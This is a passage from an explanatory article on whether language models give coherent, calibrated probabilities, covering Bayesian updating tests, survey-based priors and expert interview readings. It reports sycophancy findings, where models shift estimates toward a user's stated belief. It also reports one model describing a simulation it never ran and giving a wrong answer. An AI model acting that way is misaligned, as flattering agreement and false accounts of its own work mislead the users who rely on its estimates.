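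Model size made little difference to the error. Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters had an error of 0.307, well below that of Mistral with seven billion. This is consistent with the trend in the coefficient, since a model can get better at ranking evidence by strength without getting the amounts right. The wording of the question could matter almost as much as the choice of model. When Atwell and colleagues asked how many times out of ten the model would call the claim true, GPT-4o mini's error rose from 0.197 to 0.420.

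Part of the error may come from asking the model awkward questions. In the task on cultural acceptability, the evidence is the country where an action takes place, so the likelihood is the probability that the action happened in, say, Egypt, given that people there would accept it. Few people could estimate that sensibly, and a model that estimates it poorly might still give a reasonable posterior. For the other two tasks, moral judgement and predicting how a conversation would end, a newer language model wrote the evidence. Two annotators checked 100 examples and judged 92% of the moral evidence and 77% of the conversation evidence high quality.

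### Finding the number at fault

When the stated and implied posteriors disagree, any of the numbers could be wrong, but an experiment about doctors and nurses gives unusually good clues about which ones are. The experiment, reported in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026), takes its design from a 2019 psychology study by Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji. A man and a woman work at the same hospital, and one is a doctor and the other a nurse. The model estimates the probability that the man is the doctor. The prompt then states that one of the two recently performed surgery (the man in half the runs, the woman in the other half), and the model gives a new probability. It also estimates what percentage of doctors and of nurses of that person's sex perform surgery.

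Vitali and Banaji ran this 420 times each with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, asking all the questions in a run in a single conversation. They compared the results with the answers of 294 people from the 2019 study.

| | Prior and likelihoods imply certainty | Stated posterior is certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 63.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.3% | 6.2% |
| People | 34.7% | 34.0% |

The models almost always answered that 0% of nurses perform surgery. That makes the likelihood ratio infinite, so these answers imply that whoever performed the surgery must be the doctor, whatever the prior. GPT-4o nevertheless gave a probability below 100% in nearly all its runs.

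The gaps were small in practical terms, and Vitali and Banaji count both models as close to human performance. When Claude gave its likelihoods last, its median posterior was 0.95, which is 0.05 below the 1.0 implied by its prior and likelihoods. But 0.95 is the more sensible answer. With a prior of two thirds, it corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 9.5, meaning that a doctor is 9.5 times as likely as a nurse to perform surgery. Claude's likelihood of zero for nurses seems less accurate, and is perhaps a rounding of "very rarely". People more often gave nurses a likelihood above zero, and their stated posteriors stayed close to the implied ones.

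Given these likelihoods, Bayes' rule would return a probability of 1, which no later evidence could lower. This is a problem for any system that asks a model for likelihoods and calculates the posterior from them. The order of the questions also mattered. When Claude gave its likelihoods first, all 210 of its posteriors were exactly 1.00. That order made its answers more coherent but quite possibly less accurate, because Claude then treated its own likelihood of zero as exact.

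The "hypocrisy" in the title comes from a second experiment. The models first made similar estimates about a pilot and a flight attendant. After some unrelated questions, they read about an imaginary Person X, who hears that a man and a woman have both performed surgery and says the man is more likely to be a doctor. They rated how intelligent, accurate, fair and just this remark was on scales from 1 to 7. Median ratings were 3 to 4 for people, 2 for GPT-4o and 1 for Claude. Vitali and Banaji conclude that the models condemn reasoning in others that they have just used themselves.

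This conclusion is weaker because the models gave nurses zero probability of performing surgery in the first experiment. If no nurse performs surgery, a man and a woman who have both performed it are certainly doctors, and Bayes' rule implies that they are equally likely to be doctors. Under those likelihoods, Person X is wrong and a low accuracy rating is coherent, although it doesn't follow that the remark is as unfair as the models rated it. The harsh ratings may still matter for value statements. Maria's prior depends on what similar nurses value, and a model that has learned to avoid generalising about groups might move that prior toward 0.50.

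Coin flips make it easier to separate a bad prior from a bad update, because the correct posterior is known exactly. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) attributes models' errors more to poor priors than to poor updating. Suppose a model judging a fair coin starts with a prior equivalent to having seen seven heads in ten flips. If it then sees 45 heads in 90 flips and updates correctly, its estimate of the probability of heads falls from 0.70 to 0.52. After only two heads in four flips, the estimate would still be 0.64. Evidence about one person's values is usually similarly limited, so a bad prior can still distort the estimate even when the model updates correctly.

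Disagreement between a model's probabilities can come from the update rather than the prior, as in a diagnostic of AutoDiscovery, a system in which a language model proposes hypotheses about data and tests them. GPT-4o's prior of 0.96 fell to 0.51 when the model updated implicitly, by stating a new probability after the evidence, and to 0.74 under an explicit update. These changes correspond to likelihood ratios of about 23 to 1 and 8 to 1 against the hypothesis. The prior was the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference. The implicit update was the larger one here, whereas the base models moved too little, so no single correction factor would fix both.

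### When the evidence is somebody's opinion

When a user states an opinion, a model may change its probability because the opinion is evidence or merely to agree with the user. Atwell and colleagues distinguish these cases by asking for the posterior in three ways. The first prompt gives only the evidence, the second adds that a named person believes the claim, and the third replaces that person with "I". If the user knows no more than the named person, any additional shift toward the claim under the third prompt is sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user.

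All the models moved toward the user's belief. Compared with the prompt without opinions, stating the user's belief added 0.40 to GPT-4o mini's log odds, 0.15 to those of Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.16 to those of the one-billion-parameter Llama. A shift of 0.40 would raise Maria's 0.82 to 0.87, and a shift of 1.16 would raise it to 0.93. Most of GPT-4o mini's shift didn't depend on the opinion being the user's, since a third person's belief added 0.32. The three-billion-parameter Llama moved slightly away from the third person's view but 0.62 toward the user's, which is much harder to defend as a response to evidence.

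Atwell and colleagues also ask whether the opinion makes the posterior less coherent. The overall effect was small, and its direction varied by model. GPT-4o mini's error fell by 0.012 and Claude Haiku's rose by 0.004. In cases where GPT-4o mini's posterior was already higher than its other numbers implied, the opinion raised the error by 0.097. In cases where the posterior had been too low, the error fell by 0.104, an improvement they describe as being right for the wrong reason. Both results follow almost automatically from the selection of cases in which the opinion raised the posterior, since raising a posterior that is already too high must increase its error.

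A more serious problem is that the implied posterior leaves out the user's opinion. Atwell and colleagues calculate it from the original evidence alone and use the same figure in all three conditions, so a model that gives the opinion the correct weight is still assigned a larger error whenever this moves its estimate away from that figure. A full test would also need the likelihoods of the user holding this opinion if the claim were true and if it were false.

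For value statements, these likelihoods depend heavily on who the user is. If Maria writes "I believe I put family first", a model should give her opinion more weight than a stranger's. If her manager writes the same thing about her, perhaps to justify a rota without overtime, the opinion may deserve very little weight. A test that compares "I" with a random first name doesn't distinguish between these cases.

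### Separate chats and time to reason

Bayes' rule is only one of the laws that probabilities should obey, and simpler ones are easier to test. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested three of them on questions about future events:

- The probabilities of an event and of its negation should add up to 1.
- If one event can't happen without another, it should not have the higher probability.
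- Two wordings of the same question should get the same probability.

Anyone who bets on probabilities that break these laws can be offered a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. In separate chats, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 50% chance that a Democrat would win the 2028 US presidential election and a 55% chance that someone who is not a Democrat would win. Someone who bought both bets at those prices would pay $1.05 for a guaranteed $1. The same model gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of Donbass at the end of October 2026 and an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%, although the second outcome can't happen without the first.

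Filbry and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B on ten scenarios for each law. When they asked the related questions in separate chats, more than half of the scenarios had a violation for almost every combination of model and law. When they asked the questions in one chat, violations fell to three of the 30 scenarios for Gemini and one for Gemma.

The rates for separate chats probably make the problem look worse than it is. Filbry and colleagues count even a discrepancy of one percentage point, and they sampled the answers with some randomness, so two answers could differ by chance. Some of the paired wordings also differ slightly in meaning. For example, a court can temporarily block a restriction on postal ballots without striking it down, so a model may reasonably give the two events different probabilities. But chance and wording don't easily explain why Gemini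 gave a 35% probability to a Chinese blockade or quarantine of Taiwan before September 2026 and an 88% probability to there being none.

Consistent answers in a shared chat can still be wrong. When the chat already contains the model's answer of 50% for the Democrat, the model can get the second answer by subtracting from 100, so if the first is wrong, the second will be too. Asking for Maria's prior and likelihoods in separate calls may produce inconsistent numbers. Asking for them all in one chat makes them more consistent, but errors in the first answers can then spread to the rest.

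To test whole sequences of updates, Filbry and colleagues used Twenty Questions, in which the model must identify an animal from yes-or-no answers. It proceeds in these steps:

1. The model lists candidate animals, which all start with the same probability.
2. After each answer, the model gives the probability that each animal fits all the answers so far. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives the stated posterior.
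3. In separate prompts, the model gives the probability of each answer for each animal. Multiplying these together and rescaling gives the implied posterior.
4. The model adds new candidates that fit the answers, and the program drops those with a poor fit.

Suppose three questions in the game have been answered, and the model gives those answers probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 if the animal is a penguin. The penguin's weight in the implied posterior is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.41, before rescaling. The model can be wrong about penguins without affecting the test, because both posteriors should contain the same mistake.

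When they answered without first reasoning through the problem, all five models drifted far from their implied posteriors after a few questions. By the end of 40 games, they gave the right animal a probability more than 30 percentage points lower than a program that applied Bayes' rule and chose its own questions. Turning on a reasoning mode helped all three models that offered one, and with it Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

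In a second test, Filbry and colleagues invented families of proteins and put the full probability distributions in the prompt, so the model only had to do the calculation. In one example, the correct posterior for a protein was 0.967. Gemma 4 31B gave 0.643 without reasoning and 0.967 with it. Harder versions have no exact formula and require a simulation. When Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't run code, it described a simulation it couldn't have performed and gave a probability of 0.847 for a protein whose correct probability was 0.261. With a Python environment, it wrote a working simulation and gave 0.266.

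These results weaken one argument for keeping the probabilities outside the language model. Filbry and colleagues compared a program that calculates beliefs externally with a simple prompt telling the model to do everything. Current reasoning models guessed the animal about as often with the prompt as with the program. Filbry and colleagues still recommend an explicit record of beliefs, partly to keep separate conversations consistent and partly so that people can inspect it.

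But most of the difficulty with Maria is in setting the likelihoods, not in calculating with them. The protein task supplied the likelihoods, and in Twenty Questions the animal almost completely determines most answers. We have no similar basis for deciding how often a nurse who prefers the pay would turn down a shift. Several refusals by one nurse may also share a hidden cause, such as tiredness, while the answers about an animal don't.

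The contradictions between separate chats are more likely than the other results to persist in newer models, since Gemma 4, a model from 2026, produced them with its reasoning mode turned on. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient results come from small base models, the largest with about 15 billion parameters. The doctor-and-nurse experiment used GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the AutoDiscovery figures come from GPT-4o. Newer models have superseded both GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most of the models that Atwell and colleagues tested are also small or superseded. The results from these older and smaller models don't justify assuming that a current reasoning model would update its probabilities too little or too much.

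### Training models to give better odds

Atwell and colleagues also tried to train the one-billion-parameter Llama to be more coherent. In one method, they fine-tuned it on the 600 items where its stated posterior had come closest to the implied one. In the other, they showed the model two candidate posteriors for an item and rewarded the one nearer to the implied posterior. Both methods significantly reduced the gap between stated and implied posteriors. Neither method requires knowing the true answer, which makes them attractive for moral questions, but both reward agreement with whatever prior and likelihoods the model started with. For example, a model that assigned zero likelihood to nurses performing surgery would be trained to be certain that a person performing surgery is not a nurse.

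Where labels exist, their other remedy is to correct the priors to match them, then multiply the odds of each stated posterior by the same factor as the odds of its prior. This reduced the average squared gap, while correcting the priors alone increased it. The reduction overstates the improvement, because the posteriors have moved to a part of the scale where the same difference in log odds is a smaller difference in probability. Suppose Maria's prior should have been 0.90 instead of 0.60, and the model had stated a posterior of 0.70 where its numbers implied 0.82. The correction multiplies all the odds by six, so the stated posterior becomes 0.93 and the implied one 0.96. The gap in probability shrinks from 0.12 to 0.03, but the gap in log odds stays the same.

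*Always Tell Me the Odds* (2025) describes a different kind of training, which teaches models to estimate fine-grained conditional probabilities. Likelihoods are conditional probabilities, so this training suits them well, and finer estimates would help most when the evidence is rare. But training a model to estimate each probability well doesn't ensure that the prior, likelihoods and posterior for one person agree, so the coherence tests would still be worth running afterwards.

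### Why coherent probabilities can still be wrong

Coherence and calibration aren't entirely independent, although Filbry and colleagues describe calibration as "an external and orthogonal criterion". A model whose answers conflict in the same direction across many cases can't be calibrated on all of them. Suppose a model gave 0.35 to each of a hundred events and 0.88 to each of their negations, the figures Gemini gave for Taiwan. Every event either happens or doesn't, so the share that happen and the share that don't must add up to 1. The model's figures add up to 1.23, so at least one set is badly calibrated.

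Conflicting probabilities can still be calibrated if the conflicts cancel out. For example, a model might correctly give 0.90 to half the statements in a set and 0.10 to the other half, but always give 0.50 to their negations. Both sets of answers are calibrated, even though no statement and its negation add up to 1. Calibration requires these pairs to add up to 1 on average, but coherence requires every pair to do so.

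Coherence is not sufficient for calibration, because a model's probabilities can satisfy every law of probability and still be unrelated to real frequencies. A reasoning model with a calculator could pass the Bayes' rule check for every nurse in the hospital using likelihoods it had made up. Testing accuracy requires an outside standard, such as the real outcomes some researchers have used to score explicit updates, or people's choices in an experiment on flight recommendations. For Maria's prior, the obvious standard is a survey of nurses.

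## Priors checked against surveys of values

A survey of values measures how many people give each answer, which makes it the closest thing to a record of who holds which value. Researchers who test language models often use two large surveys, the US General Social Survey and the World Values Survey. The first covers Americans' views on subjects such as trust, abortion and the roles of men and women. The second covers views on religion, work, politics and morality around the world. According to *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025), the seventh wave of the World Values Survey covered 66 countries and regions, with more than 1,000 respondents in each. *Conditional Values* (2026) uses provisional data from an eighth wave, with 40,960 respondents from 24 country samples.

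### Scoring a group and scoring a person

To test a prior about a group, a researcher compares the shares a model predicts with the shares in a survey. Suppose 60% of the surveyed nurses in Maria's hospital say family time matters more to them than pay, 25% say pay matters more, and 15% say the two matter equally. A model predicts 80%, 15% and 5%. The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences, or (0.20 + 0.10 + 0.10)/2 = 0.20. Someone who knew nothing about nurses might guess an even split over the three answers, which would have a distance of 0.27, so the model does only a little better than that.

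Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, turn this comparison into a score:

score = 100 × (1 − distance of the model's prediction / distance of an even split)

The model in the example scores 25. In practice the divisor is averaged over a whole dataset, because it would be zero for any question on which people divide evenly. Hu and colleagues tested 45 models on 20 datasets, ranging from moral dilemmas to national opinion surveys. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below zero. Letting Claude reason at length didn't help. Training models to follow instructions made them better at questions on which most people agree and worse at questions that divide people. The models had the most trouble with religious and ideological groups. This is a problem for estimating priors on value statements, which often divide people along those lines.

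A model can predict a group well and still predict its members poorly. Suppose 60 of 100 nurses put family first. A model that gives every nurse a probability of 0.60 matches that share exactly and has a Brier score of 0.24. A model that gives 1 to 60 nurses chosen at random and 0 to the other 40 also matches the share, but on average it is wrong about 48 nurses and has a Brier score of 0.48. A model can also predict individuals better but the group worse. If it must name each nurse's most likely answer and has no information that distinguishes them, it does best by choosing family every time. It is then right about 60 nurses, but it puts the share who put family first at 100% instead of 60%.

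### Language models against a demographic lookup

In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) tested predictions about individuals. They gave four models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B) the demographic profile of a real respondent and compared the models' predictions with that person's answers. For the ten US questions, the profiles contained age, sex, race, education, region, political views and party. For the 16 World Values Survey questions, they contained age group, sex, education, country and whether the person lived in a town or the countryside. The World Values Survey questions covered 63 countries, and 11 of the 16 used a ten-point scale. The models answered for about 100 respondents per question, twice under each of two prompts. One prompt asked for the single answer this specific person would give, and the other asked for a probability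 for every option.

Four predictors that use no language model served as baselines. Each learned from half the respondents, and the test used people from the other half:

- The most common answer to the question.
- A lookup of how people with the same demographics answered, which switches to a broader group when it has fewer than 20 matching people.
- A logistic regression on the demographics.
- A random forest, which combines 300 decision trees.

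The table gives accuracy under the single-answer prompt and Brier scores under the probability prompt. This Brier score sums the squared errors over all options, so on a yes-or-no question it is twice as large as the version used so far.

| Model | US accuracy (lookup 0.589) | World accuracy (lookup 0.388) | US Brier, model / lookup | World Brier, model / lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.587 | 0.170 | 0.52 / 0.50 | 0.80 / 0.71 |
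| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.563 | 0.236 | 0.52 / 0.50 | 0.81 / 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.179 | 0.62 / 0.50 | 0.89 / 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.569 | 0.249 | 0.53 / 0.50 | 0.82 / 0.74 |

No model beat the lookup on the US survey under either prompt, though several roughly tied with it. The logistic regression reached 0.622 and the random forest 0.583. On the World Values Survey, the models scored 13.9 to 21.8 percentage points below the lookup, partly because the scoring required an exact match on a ten-point scale. The gap was much smaller when Chen and colleagues gave credit for near misses, with Sonnet's answers off by 1.84 points on average and the lookup's by 1.74.

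The Brier scores matter more for priors, because they assess the probabilities themselves. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probabilities it holds. If all the questions counted equally, an even split over the options would score about 0.61 on the US survey and 0.85 on the World Values Survey. Sonnet's US score of 0.52 is therefore most of the way from an even split to the lookup's score, while its world score of 0.81 is only about a third of the way. The smaller Llama did worse than an even split on both surveys, although it failed to give usable probabilities for 57% of the US cases and 85% of the world cases. Haiku failed on 40% of the world cases.

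Log-loss, another proper scoring rule, is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the answer the person chose. Sonnet's log-loss was only slightly worse than the lookup's, at 0.84 against 0.81 on the US survey and 1.88 against 1.85 on the other. Log-loss may have reduced the lookup's lead because it penalizes near-zero probabilities very heavily, and a lookup built from as few as 20 people will sometimes give a near-zero probability to an answer that somebody chooses.

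Neither score isolates calibration, because a model that can't tell people apart also scores badly. But Chen and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in answers lies between demographic groups, and found that the models exaggerated it, which suggests extreme probabilities. In the US survey, political views account for about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles, compared with 60% to 69% in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, they account for about 1.5% in the survey and as much as 67% in the models' answers.

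The single-answer prompt produces some of this exaggeration automatically. If 55% of liberals and 45% of conservatives agree with something, politics accounts for 1% of the variation. A model that correctly names the most common answer in each group will predict that every liberal agrees and every conservative disagrees, which makes politics account for all of the variation. The exaggeration also appeared with the probability prompt, which doesn't force it. Sonnet's median excess was about 10 percentage points on both surveys, and the larger Llama's was 3 on the US survey and 5 on the other.

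The predictions for whole populations were much better. With the probability prompt, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between predicted and real shares (0 if they are identical, 1 if they don't overlap) was 0.011–0.023 on the US survey and, for the three models other than the smaller Llama, 0.037–0.046 on the World Values Survey. With the single-answer prompt, it rose to 0.056–0.090 on the US survey and 0.23–0.38 on the World Values Survey. So a model's estimate of the share of nurses who put family first deserves more trust than its estimate that Maria, who is 45, religious and conservative, is far more likely than her colleagues to do so.

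Even the better estimates depend on details that should be irrelevant. Listing the options in reverse order changed 9.8% of Sonnet's single answers on the US survey and 14.3% on the World Values Survey. Rerunning the same US prompts changed 1% to 3% of the two Claude models' answers.

### Asking for a forecast or for a performance

We can ask a model to answer as if it were Maria, or to say how Maria would answer. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the difference matters. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B answered 101 World Values Survey questions in seven languages, for 13 combinations of language and country, such as Arabic in Jordan. They answered each question under four prompts, giving 21,008 responses. The first prompt asked the question in the local language and named no country.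 The second said that the user was from the country, the third told the model to answer as if it were from there, and the fourth asked how someone from there would answer.

The score is the distance between a model's plain answer in English and the distribution of human answers in the country, minus the same distance with the prompt added. A positive score means that the prompt moved the model's answer closer to the answers of people in that country.

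| Model | Local language only | User is from the country | Role-play | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Forecasting beat role-play in all 13 combinations for GPT-5.4 and Gemini, in 11 for Qwen and in 7 for Claude. Every version of the prompt ended by telling the model to pick the option nearest its own view if it was unsure. This is the wrong instruction for forecasting, and the advantage might have been larger without it. Gemini's result excludes the 21% of cases in which it gave no usable answer, often because it refused.

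The models gave single answers, which can't match a divided population, so these scores don't measure the error in a prior. If a country splits 60 to 40 on a yes-or-no question, even the better answer has a distance of 0.40. GPT-5.4's average distance under the forecast prompt was 0.27, and part of that would remain even if the model knew every country's figures exactly.

The gains varied widely by subject. Answers about religion and science improved most, by 0.187 for both GPT-5.4 and Qwen. Answers about economic fairness and work, the subjects closest to Maria's choice between family and pay, improved by 0.111 for GPT-5.4 and 0.130 for Gemini. Trust in institutions and views on democracy remained difficult, and Qwen's answers on both moved slightly away from the human ones. Jordan had the largest gains for three of the four models. For Britain, Canada and the United States, GPT-5.4 gained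 only 0.010 to 0.025, and Qwen got worse. Wedgwood and colleagues suggest that models handle large, well-known cultural contrasts better than the small, selective adjustments these countries need.

The answer format also matters. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) compared several ways of getting probabilities for individual respondents and found that asking the model to write out a distribution gave the best Brier scores, while token probabilities were often poorly calibrated. Hu and colleagues likewise found that written percentages did much better than token probabilities for models trained to follow instructions. A good way to get a prior for Maria is therefore to ask the model, in the third person, what percentage of nurses like her would give each answer.

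### How little a profile adds

*Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, October 2026) measured how much anyone could learn from a profile. The data come from 263 Lithuanian employees who answered 68 questions about their performance at work, engagement and attitudes to change. These questions are not about values, and the sample is small, but the test is unusually clean. It used fourteen "decision models", a new type of language model that returns a probability for each point on a scale and writes no text. The models received eleven facts about each of 100 employees, including age, education, position and length of service.

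The baseline was the population distribution, which gives everyone the same prediction, the answer frequencies of the 163 other employees. Predictions were compared using the ranked probability score, a relative of the Brier score for ordered scales that penalizes near misses less than distant ones. A regression trained on the profiles and answers of the same 163 people beat the baseline by only 1.0% (95% interval 0.1% to 1.8%), so people with the same profile evidently answer very differently.

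All fourteen decision models did worse than the population distribution, by between 6% and 55%. An even split over the scale was 42% worse, which was still better than two of the models. Most of the loss came from misjudging employees in general, not from failing to tell them apart. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė replaced every individual forecast with the model's own average forecast, the results were still 7% to 51% worse than the population distribution.

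The models' forecasts ranked people on each question about as well as the regression did, with correlations between 0.10 and 0.19, compared with 0.15 for the regression. But the forecasts differed between people much more than such weak correlations justify. The exaggerated effect of politics in the US survey is the same fault. Here it can't be an effect of single answers, because these models return only probabilities.

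Repeated sampling produced even worse forecasts. For each of 31 ordinary language models, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė sampled about 20 answers per employee and used the answer frequencies as the forecast. These forecasts were 41% to 104% worse than the population distribution. The models mostly gave the same answer for an employee each time.

Newer models may not solve the problem. On a broader measure of resemblance to the human sample, the newest release scored lower than its predecessor in 8 of 10 product lines, and 5 of those declines were statistically significant. The models that declined included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. All the models ran with minimal reasoning, so the result may not hold when models do more reasoning before answering. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė suggest that training assistants to give moderate answers may be responsible, but they did not test this.

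### Shrinking a prior toward the base rate

Most of the decision models' loss disappeared after a simple correction, which mixes each forecast with the population distribution:

corrected prior = w × model's prior + (1 − w) × base rate

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė chose the weight w for each employee based on how well it worked for the other employees. The best weights were between 0.05 and 0.25, so the corrected forecasts were mostly the base rate. These forecasts ranged from 0.5% worse than the population distribution to 0.9% better, and no model's advantage was large enough to rule out chance.

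Maria's hospital could make the same correction. Suppose 200 of its nurses take a survey and 120 of them put family first, a base rate of 0.60. Without seeing the answers, a model gives 100 of these nurses a prior of 0.90 and the other 100 a prior of 0.30. In the first group 65 turn out to put family first, and in the second 55 do. The model has put the two groups in the right order, but it predicted a difference of 60 points where the real one is 10. A weight of 1/6 fixes this:

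| | First group | Second group | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's prior | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.300 |
| Base rate for everyone | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.240 |
| Corrected prior (w = 1/6) | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.2375 |

The model's own priors score 25% worse than the base rate, and the corrected ones score 1% better, much like the results for the Lithuanian employees. (A real test would choose the weight on one set of nurses and score it on another.)

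Maria did not take the survey, but the model gives her 0.90 too, so her corrected prior is 1/6 × 0.90 + 5/6 × 0.60 = 0.65. If she then turns down overtime, with the likelihood ratio of 3 used before, her posterior is 0.85. The uncorrected prior would have given 0.96. The odds at 0.90 are almost five times the odds at 0.65, so the model's overconfidence has about as much effect as one and a half refusals of overtime.

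A single weight for every subject is crude. Given the differences that Wedgwood and colleagues found, a model might deserve more weight on religion than on trust in government, but estimating separate weights takes more survey data. The base rate can also be unreliable if it comes from few people. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) addresses this with empirical-Bayes shrinkage, which pulls each group's observed figure toward a fitted line, more strongly when the group's sampling error is large.

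The hospital could estimate each ward's share similarly, using the hospital average of 0.60 in place of the line. If 9 of the 10 nurses on Maria's ward put family first, the sampling variance is about 0.6 × 0.4/10 = 0.024. Suppose the true shares differ between wards with a variance of 0.01. The ward's own figure then gets a weight of 0.01/(0.01 + 0.024), or 0.29, and the estimate for the ward is 0.60 + 0.29 × 0.30 = 0.69. If 90 of 100 nurses had given that answer, the weight would be 0.81 and the estimate 0.84.

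### Why some studies find better results

Some researchers have had more success by giving the model more information about people. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) turned World Values Survey respondents' answers to certain value questions into short descriptions of those people. A model then answered other survey questions as each person, and the researchers averaged its answers over many people to predict the country's average. In most combinations of 12 models and ten countries, this was more accurate than naming the country or describing people's demographics. The gains were largest for countries that appear less in training data, such as Ghana.

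The models' answers were still too uniform, so Abels and colleagues spread them out without changing the average:

new probability of answer k ∝ p_k^(1/T) × exp(β r_k)

Here p_k is the model's probability for answer k and r_k is the answer's position on the scale. A value of T above 1 flattens the distribution, and β then restores the original average. With T = 2, probabilities of 5%, 80% and 15% on a three-point scale become about 15%, 60% and 25%, and the average stays at 2.10. They estimated T from the spread of human answers to other questions, so the method needs some survey data, but not on the question being estimated.

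These results are consistent with the failures on individuals. The model was updating on each person's answers to other value questions, which are more informative about that person than age and education are, whereas Chen and colleagues supplied only a demographic profile. Abels and colleagues also predicted national averages, in which many errors about individuals cancel out, and they don't claim to predict individuals. They compared their method with other prompts but not with a regression on the same answers, which might have done as well.

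Better information can also improve predictions about individuals. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė cite work by Park and colleagues, who gave models transcripts of long interviews with 1,052 Americans. The models predicted the interviewees' answers to the General Social Survey almost as well as the interviewees' own earlier answers did. Models given only demographic facts did worse.

*Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) reports that training on a large collection of survey results markedly improved predictions of how groups answer, including groups and subjects that were not in the training data. Results for individuals are more mixed. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė describe a study by Kim and Lee in which a model trained on the General Social Survey filled in people's missing answers well but did less well on questions that nobody had yet been asked.

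Differences in method make it hard to compare studies. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) notes that some evaluations take only one answer from a model and often don't report how they sampled it. Published survey results may also be in the models' training text, which would make the models look better than they are at predicting what share of a group gives each answer.

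The choice of baseline probably explains the most. The lookup that beat every model on the World Values Survey used real answers to the same questions from the same countries. Anyone with such data already has a good prior and hardly needs a language model. A hospital that can survey even a hundred nurses, for example, should start from their answers. People are more likely to ask a model for a prior when nobody has run the survey and the alternative is something like an even split. By that standard, the better models are useful, though only modestly so on values across the world.

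### What surveys leave out

A survey can supply one kind of likelihood: the probability that people who gave one answer also gave another. It can show how often nurses who put family first also say they would like shorter hours, but not how often they turn down overtime. A model could therefore match every percentage in the survey and still give Maria's refusals far too much weight.

Surveys also record what people say when asked, which may differ from what they would say after thinking it over. Suppose all the nurses in the hospital spent a month going through their finances. If a third of the 60% who had put family first then changed their minds, along with an eighth of the others, the share would fall to 45%. An interviewer who asked the nurses for their reasons might have predicted this, but nobody could have predicted it from the survey alone. If a model had given the nurses a prior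 of 0.50 for their considered view, a correction with a weight of 1/6 would raise it to 0.58, which is further from 45% even though it would score better against the survey.

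## Model estimates compared with human experts

Expert readings of long interviews are another standard for judging a model's estimates. *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?* (Kostina, Dikaiakos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models read such interviews as experts do. It used 12 two-hour interviews with people in China about their hopes, anxieties and aspirations and the social problems facing their families. Translators put the interviews into English, and six experts (anthropologists, economists and investment specialists) worked on them independently.

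The experts used a scheme by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which sorts 58 specific values into ten broad types: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Each expert chose the specific values that stood out in an interview, and a majority vote on the matching types gave the interviewee's top three. Maria's values don't fit into one type, because caring for her relatives would count as benevolence but worrying about whether they can pay the rent would count as security.

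A top-three list contains no probabilities. It resembles a posterior, but neither the experts nor the models stated a prior or a likelihood.

### Reading values from interviews

The six experts often disagreed. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement among several judges, was 0.389, where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means as much disagreement as random answers would produce. Their disagreement was therefore about 61% of the chance level. Kostina and colleagues compared each expert with the combined judgement of the other five to find out how well a good reader could do on such a task. They called the average result the human ceiling.

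The main score, F1, is here the percentage of the top three values that a reader gets right. Rank-biased overlap also depends on their order and gives most weight to the top of the list. Four open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, ranked the ten value types under eight set-ups, which combined each of four prompts with either the whole transcript or pieces of about 5,000 tokens.

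| Reader | F1 | Rank overlap | Variation | Correlation with experts' disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 56.6 | 37.1 | 0.202 | 0.457 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52.1 | 34.7 | 0.147 | 0.328 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 50.3 | 30.4 | 0.280 | 0.379 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 8B | 24.9 | 17.9 | 0.254 | 0.309 |
| Experts | 58.2 | 52.0 | 0.252 | – |

Qwen found about 1.7 of the three values on average, almost as many as a single expert, but it was much worse at ranking them. Picking three values at random would give an F1 of 30, so DeepSeek did worse than chance. The paper doesn't report a harder baseline, which would be to name the same three values for everybody. The base rate did well on surveys, and this baseline might too if most of the 12 people had similar values.

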